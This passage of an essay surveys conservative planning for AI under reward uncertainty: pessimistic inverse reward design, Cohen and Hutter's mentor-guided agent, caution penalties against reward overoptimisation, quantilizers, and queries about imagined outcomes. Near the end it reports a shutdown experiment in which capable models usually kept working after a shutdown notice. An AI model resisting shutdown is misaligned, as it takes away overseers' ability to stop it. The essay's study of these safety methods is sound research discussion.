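A robot that maximises expected reward acts only on the average of the reward functions in this set, however much they disagree. Suppose the long way round is worth 5 under every function. The short cut is worth 6 plus the value Alice places on lava, which is equally likely to be +10 or −10. The short cut is then worth either 16 or −4, an average of 6, so the robot drives through the lava. It would do the same if the two lava values were +1 and −1, or +1,000 and −1,000, because the average would still be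 6.

The robot's starting assumptions make lava as likely to be wonderful as terrible, and nothing Alice did has tested those chances. If they are right, the gamble is a good one and the robot's choice is defensible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use pessimistic planning instead. The robot samples reward functions from the set and picks the route whose lowest value under them is highest. The lowest value is −4 for the short cut and 5 for the long way round, so the robot takes the long way.

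The researchers tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland, counting how often the robot entered a lava square. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. When the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, including lava, the pessimistic planner reliably avoided lava, while the literal planner drove into it. When lava looked like the target on one sensor and like grass on another, the pessimistic planner still headed for the real target, where both sensors indicated the target.

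In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each square. Pessimistic planning still helped. But every method did much worse when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. This happened because the software sometimes labelled lava as the target, and a planner can't be cautious about something unfamiliar if an earlier step has classified it as familiar.

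Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unforeseen pot of gold. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) found a similar problem in another grid world. While the reward was still uncertain, a cautious planner stayed near its starting square and earned far less than it could have.

Liampas tried samples of 10 and 100 reward functions. If 1% of the possible functions give a plan a very low score, a sample of 10 will include at least one of them about 10% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 63% of the time. The sample size, a technical setting, can therefore determine whether the robot rejects the plan.

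### Where to put zero

Worst-case planning compares scores from different reward functions, but each function's zero point is arbitrary. Choice data can't determine it because they reveal only differences between scores. Changing a zero point does no harm when a planner averages the functions, because every action's average shifts by the same amount. But in worst-case planning, it can change which function gives an action its lowest score.

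Suppose two functions fit the data. Under function X, going somewhere is 3 better than staying put. Under function Y, it is 1 worse.

| | Stay | Go |
|---|---|---|
| X, with staying set to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Y, with staying set to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Worst case** | **0** | **−1** |
| X, with going set to 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Y, with going set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Worst case** | **−3** | **0** |

The robot stays in the first case and goes in the second, although the preferences are identical.

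The planner therefore needs a reference outcome that scores the same under every function. One candidate is the robot's starting position, which tends to make the robot stay put when the functions disagree. Another is the average of what the robot would have encountered on the training map, which makes it try to behave as it would have there. The training average worked best in preliminary tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who think it did so because the two maps were so similar. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

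For the island, the choice of reference largely determines the policy. If "the bridge stays open" scores zero under every function, the system will close the bridge only if every function in its sample favours closing it. Kanwal and Tran's discussion suggests that this strict rule would often lead to inaction. If "the bridge is closed" scores zero, the system will close the bridge unless every function favours keeping it open. The first reference seems right on an ordinary night and the second when a pier has cracked. People have to choose between them, because the data used to train the reward model don't determine which reference to use.

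### Pessimism about the world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case planning to beliefs about how the world works. Its theoretical agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent keeps many models of the world and gives more weight to those that have predicted events well. It takes the most likely models until their combined weight exceeds a threshold, β, then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. For example, if four models have weights of 60%, 25%, 11% and 4% and β is 95%, the agent plans for the worst case among the first three.

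The agent also has a mentor, perhaps a person, who can act in its place. The agent hands over control when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst-case value, or when every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened, such as the closure of the island's bridge. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the bridge closes, then predicts zero reward for ever. Nothing the agent observes while the bridge is open can count against this model, just as nothing on a map without lava can show what Alice thinks of lava. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model, which gives closing the bridge a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will do something else or hand over to the mentor.

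A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has told it that the event would be bad. The theorem covers any event that a computer can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The agent doesn't need a separate reference point either, because zero is the lowest possible reward.

The guarantee may require extreme pessimism. The probability that it holds is at least

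1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the true model's initial weight and c is the weight of the zero-reward model relative to the true one. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 99.99995%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help, because the agent could learn from it and begin with a larger w.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also outperform the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and one earns twice as much reward as the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

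The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so the agent would also leave the first railway to its mentor. Described in enough detail, every day includes something that has never happened before, so a very high β could also stop the agent from causing harmless new events. The cracked bridge also presents a practical difficulty, because the mentor would have to be awake at midnight. Cohen and Hutter don't offer a workable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, but they hope their design will inspire approximations.

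### Penalising unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a more practical form of pessimism in *From Curiosity to Caution*. A language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Picking from more answers improved accuracy at first and then reduced it, the usual pattern of overoptimisation.

Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The training data were the language model's own answers to school maths questions, so the network's predictions were accurate for typical answers and poor for unusual ones. Its prediction error therefore measured how unusual an answer was. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

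The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct when there were 512 to choose from.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school maths, caution improved accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 15.5% is a relative gain. It compares the best result with caution, at any number of answers, to the result with the reward model alone at 512 answers. The reward model's best result alone was 79.3%, so a developer who knew when to stop adding answers would have gained about three points from caution.

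On the other two tests, choosing the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model at all.

In one example, a question said that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does 400 pounds. A long, neatly numbered answer gave Raymond 50 pounds instead of 200 and didn't present the result in the required format. The reward model alone ranked this answer first out of 1,000, but adding caution moved it to 996th. The method probably detected the missing format, since the network doesn't check arithmetic.

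The penalty therefore measures how unfamiliar an answer is, which happened to correlate with incorrectness in these tests. A brilliant answer in an unexpected form would also lose points. Making the network more accurate didn't help, because it then learned to predict unusual answers too. These tests also had right answers, whereas people may have no view about an unprecedented outcome. In that case, the penalty may show that the outcome is unfamiliar but not whether people would come to want it.

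Caution avoids the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answer ranks first. Someone still has to choose the penalty's weight, though a fairly wide range of weights worked well on school maths.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

A system can also limit how far it departs from what people usually do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such rule, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer weights a range of actions, for example by how likely a person would be to take them. The system ranks the actions by score, then picks at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction, keeping the same relative weights.

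A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions takes a tenth of the original probability and scales it up to one, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as before. Suppose one transport manager in a million would demolish the bridge, and a faulty reward model gives demolition the highest score. A system that maximises the score will demolish the bridge, while the quantilizer will do so with a probability of one in 100,000.

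The same reasoning gives a limit on the expected harm that the score doesn't capture. MIRI reports that this expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour for a system that picks from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times for one that picks from the top 1%. The system needs no information about those harms. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor's original setting assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only make things worse. That assumption suits a designer worried about disasters, but it leaves out any benefits that the score has missed.

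MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. If a disaster requires five particular choices in a row, and the system picks from the top 10% each time, the disaster can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

For an unprecedented outcome, it may be unclear which actions count as ordinary. No manager on the island has dealt with a cracked pier. If the designer uses records of normal nights, leaving the bridge open will get nearly all the weight, and the quantilizer will probably do that too. If the designer asks managers what they would do about a cracked pier, their answers may depend on how the designer describes the damage.

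### Asking about imagined outcomes

All of these rules make a system more careful without telling it what people want. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, suggest asking people about possible events before the system acts. Their method, called ReQueST, first builds a simulator from records of how the environment behaves. It then searches the simulator for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

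- behaviour on which several reward models disagree
- behaviour that scores very highly, which may reveal outcomes the reward model overrates
- behaviour that scores very badly
- behaviour unlike anything in earlier questions

A user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, the system refits its reward models, and the process repeats.

In one test, the system had to reach a goal without falling into a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any of them, and it never fell in. Systems that asked users only about positions they had reached in training didn't recognise any part of the trap, and they failed 75% of the time. The users in these tests were computer programs that always answered correctly.

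*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. A simulated robot had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the simulator. Raters then needed only ten hours to rate video clips generated by the simulator, drawing a curve to show how good each moment was.

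The robot trained with ReQueST collected two of the three apples on average. A robot trained by ordinary trial and error collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by the contractors' mistakes.

Rahtz and colleagues told these contractors to give higher ratings for approaching an apple and negative ones for being near the edge, so the ratings didn't express the contractors' own preferences. The experiment therefore shows that people can use imagined scenes to communicate a goal they already know, but not that they can use them to work out what they want. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise danger when they see it, and warn that this may not hold for more advanced systems.

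A related method can uncover preferences that a designer forgot to mention. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight. She leaves this out of her reward function because her booking system never wrongly chose an overnight flight in training. The system then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second because avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than saving $2. Mindermann and colleagues also simulated their users' answers.

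### When the question creates the answer

Alice already knew how much she valued a night's sleep. But if people form a preference only when asked, a question about an imagined outcome may create the preference that the system then records as one they already had. Liampas admits that the simulated users in these experiments know their true reward function, which real people don't.

Choosing informative questions can make this worse. Mindermann and colleagues' system picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the true reward, allowing for random errors in the answers. It doesn't allow for changes in wording that shift everyone's answers in the same direction. The system may therefore ask about something nobody has an opinion on, because that is where it is most uncertain.

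Suppose a system initially assigns a 50% probability to the islanders wanting a car-free island, and assumes that each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right. After three answers in favour, that probability rises to 99.9%. If the phrase "free of through traffic" produced all three answers, they are mostly evidence about the effect of the phrase. A pessimistic planner would then drop the reward functions that give a low score to closing the island to cars, and would no longer have a reason to be cautious about closing it.

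Asking people is still useful where they have firm views that the data happen not to cover. Almost everyone would say a robot shouldn't drive into lava, however the question was worded. A short conversation with Alice would have solved the problem that inverse reward design has to work around.

Asking people questions can also help a system find where their preferences are missing or unsettled. Suppose 97% of people reject driving through lava under one wording and 95% under another, while support for closing the bridge still depends heavily on the wording. An engineer could use the lava answers to narrow the set of reward functions and keep the set wide for the bridge. Averaging the bridge answers would hide the effect of wording, which is the most useful result. Reddy and colleagues point out that users who see the system's questions can notice when the remaining ones are "genuinely ambiguous".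 For this to help, users need a way to report the ambiguity, such as a "no opinion" button.

Simpler questions may also be safer, since anchors changed the price people put on an unpleasant noise but not where they ranked it among other nuisances. This suggests that a label such as "unsafe" should be more reliable than a precise rating. But Rahtz and colleagues found that a robot trained only on three labels barely managed to collect one apple, partly because so few of the first clips showed a robot eating an apple. Coarse labels may therefore be enough to teach a system to avoid disasters, but little else.

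When people have no settled view, asking them a question can at least start the careful process Slovic recommends for forming one. The islanders could hear the arguments, see the ferry timetable and talk to their neighbours before answering.

### Written rules for language models

Developers also give language models written guidance for situations nobody has foreseen. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, which includes being helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". An earlier version was a list of separate principles. When Anthropic introduced the new version, it said that models need to understand the reasons behind its wishes to "exercise good judgment across a wide range of novel situations". The new version still includes some fixed rules for high-stakes behaviour, which Anthropic says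 can make a model more predictable.

A model still has to extrapolate from broad principles. They should work well when a new case resembles a familiar one, as with the albino snake, but less well when two principles conflict for the first time, as in the burning pet shop. Part of Anthropic's answer is to keep people able to correct the model. According to The Decoder, the company says current models may have flawed beliefs or values, or may misunderstand the context. Human oversight helps because it doesn't depend on the model correctly predicting what people would want.

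Written guidance works only if models follow it. In the shutdown experiment that Thorstad discusses, the most capable models usually carried on after a shutdown notice, but two of them almost always stopped when explicitly instructed to comply. That instruction covered a situation the researchers had foreseen. To test behaviour in novel situations, researchers could give models tasks that no instruction covers, make some mistakes reversible and others permanent, and count how often the models stop to ask.
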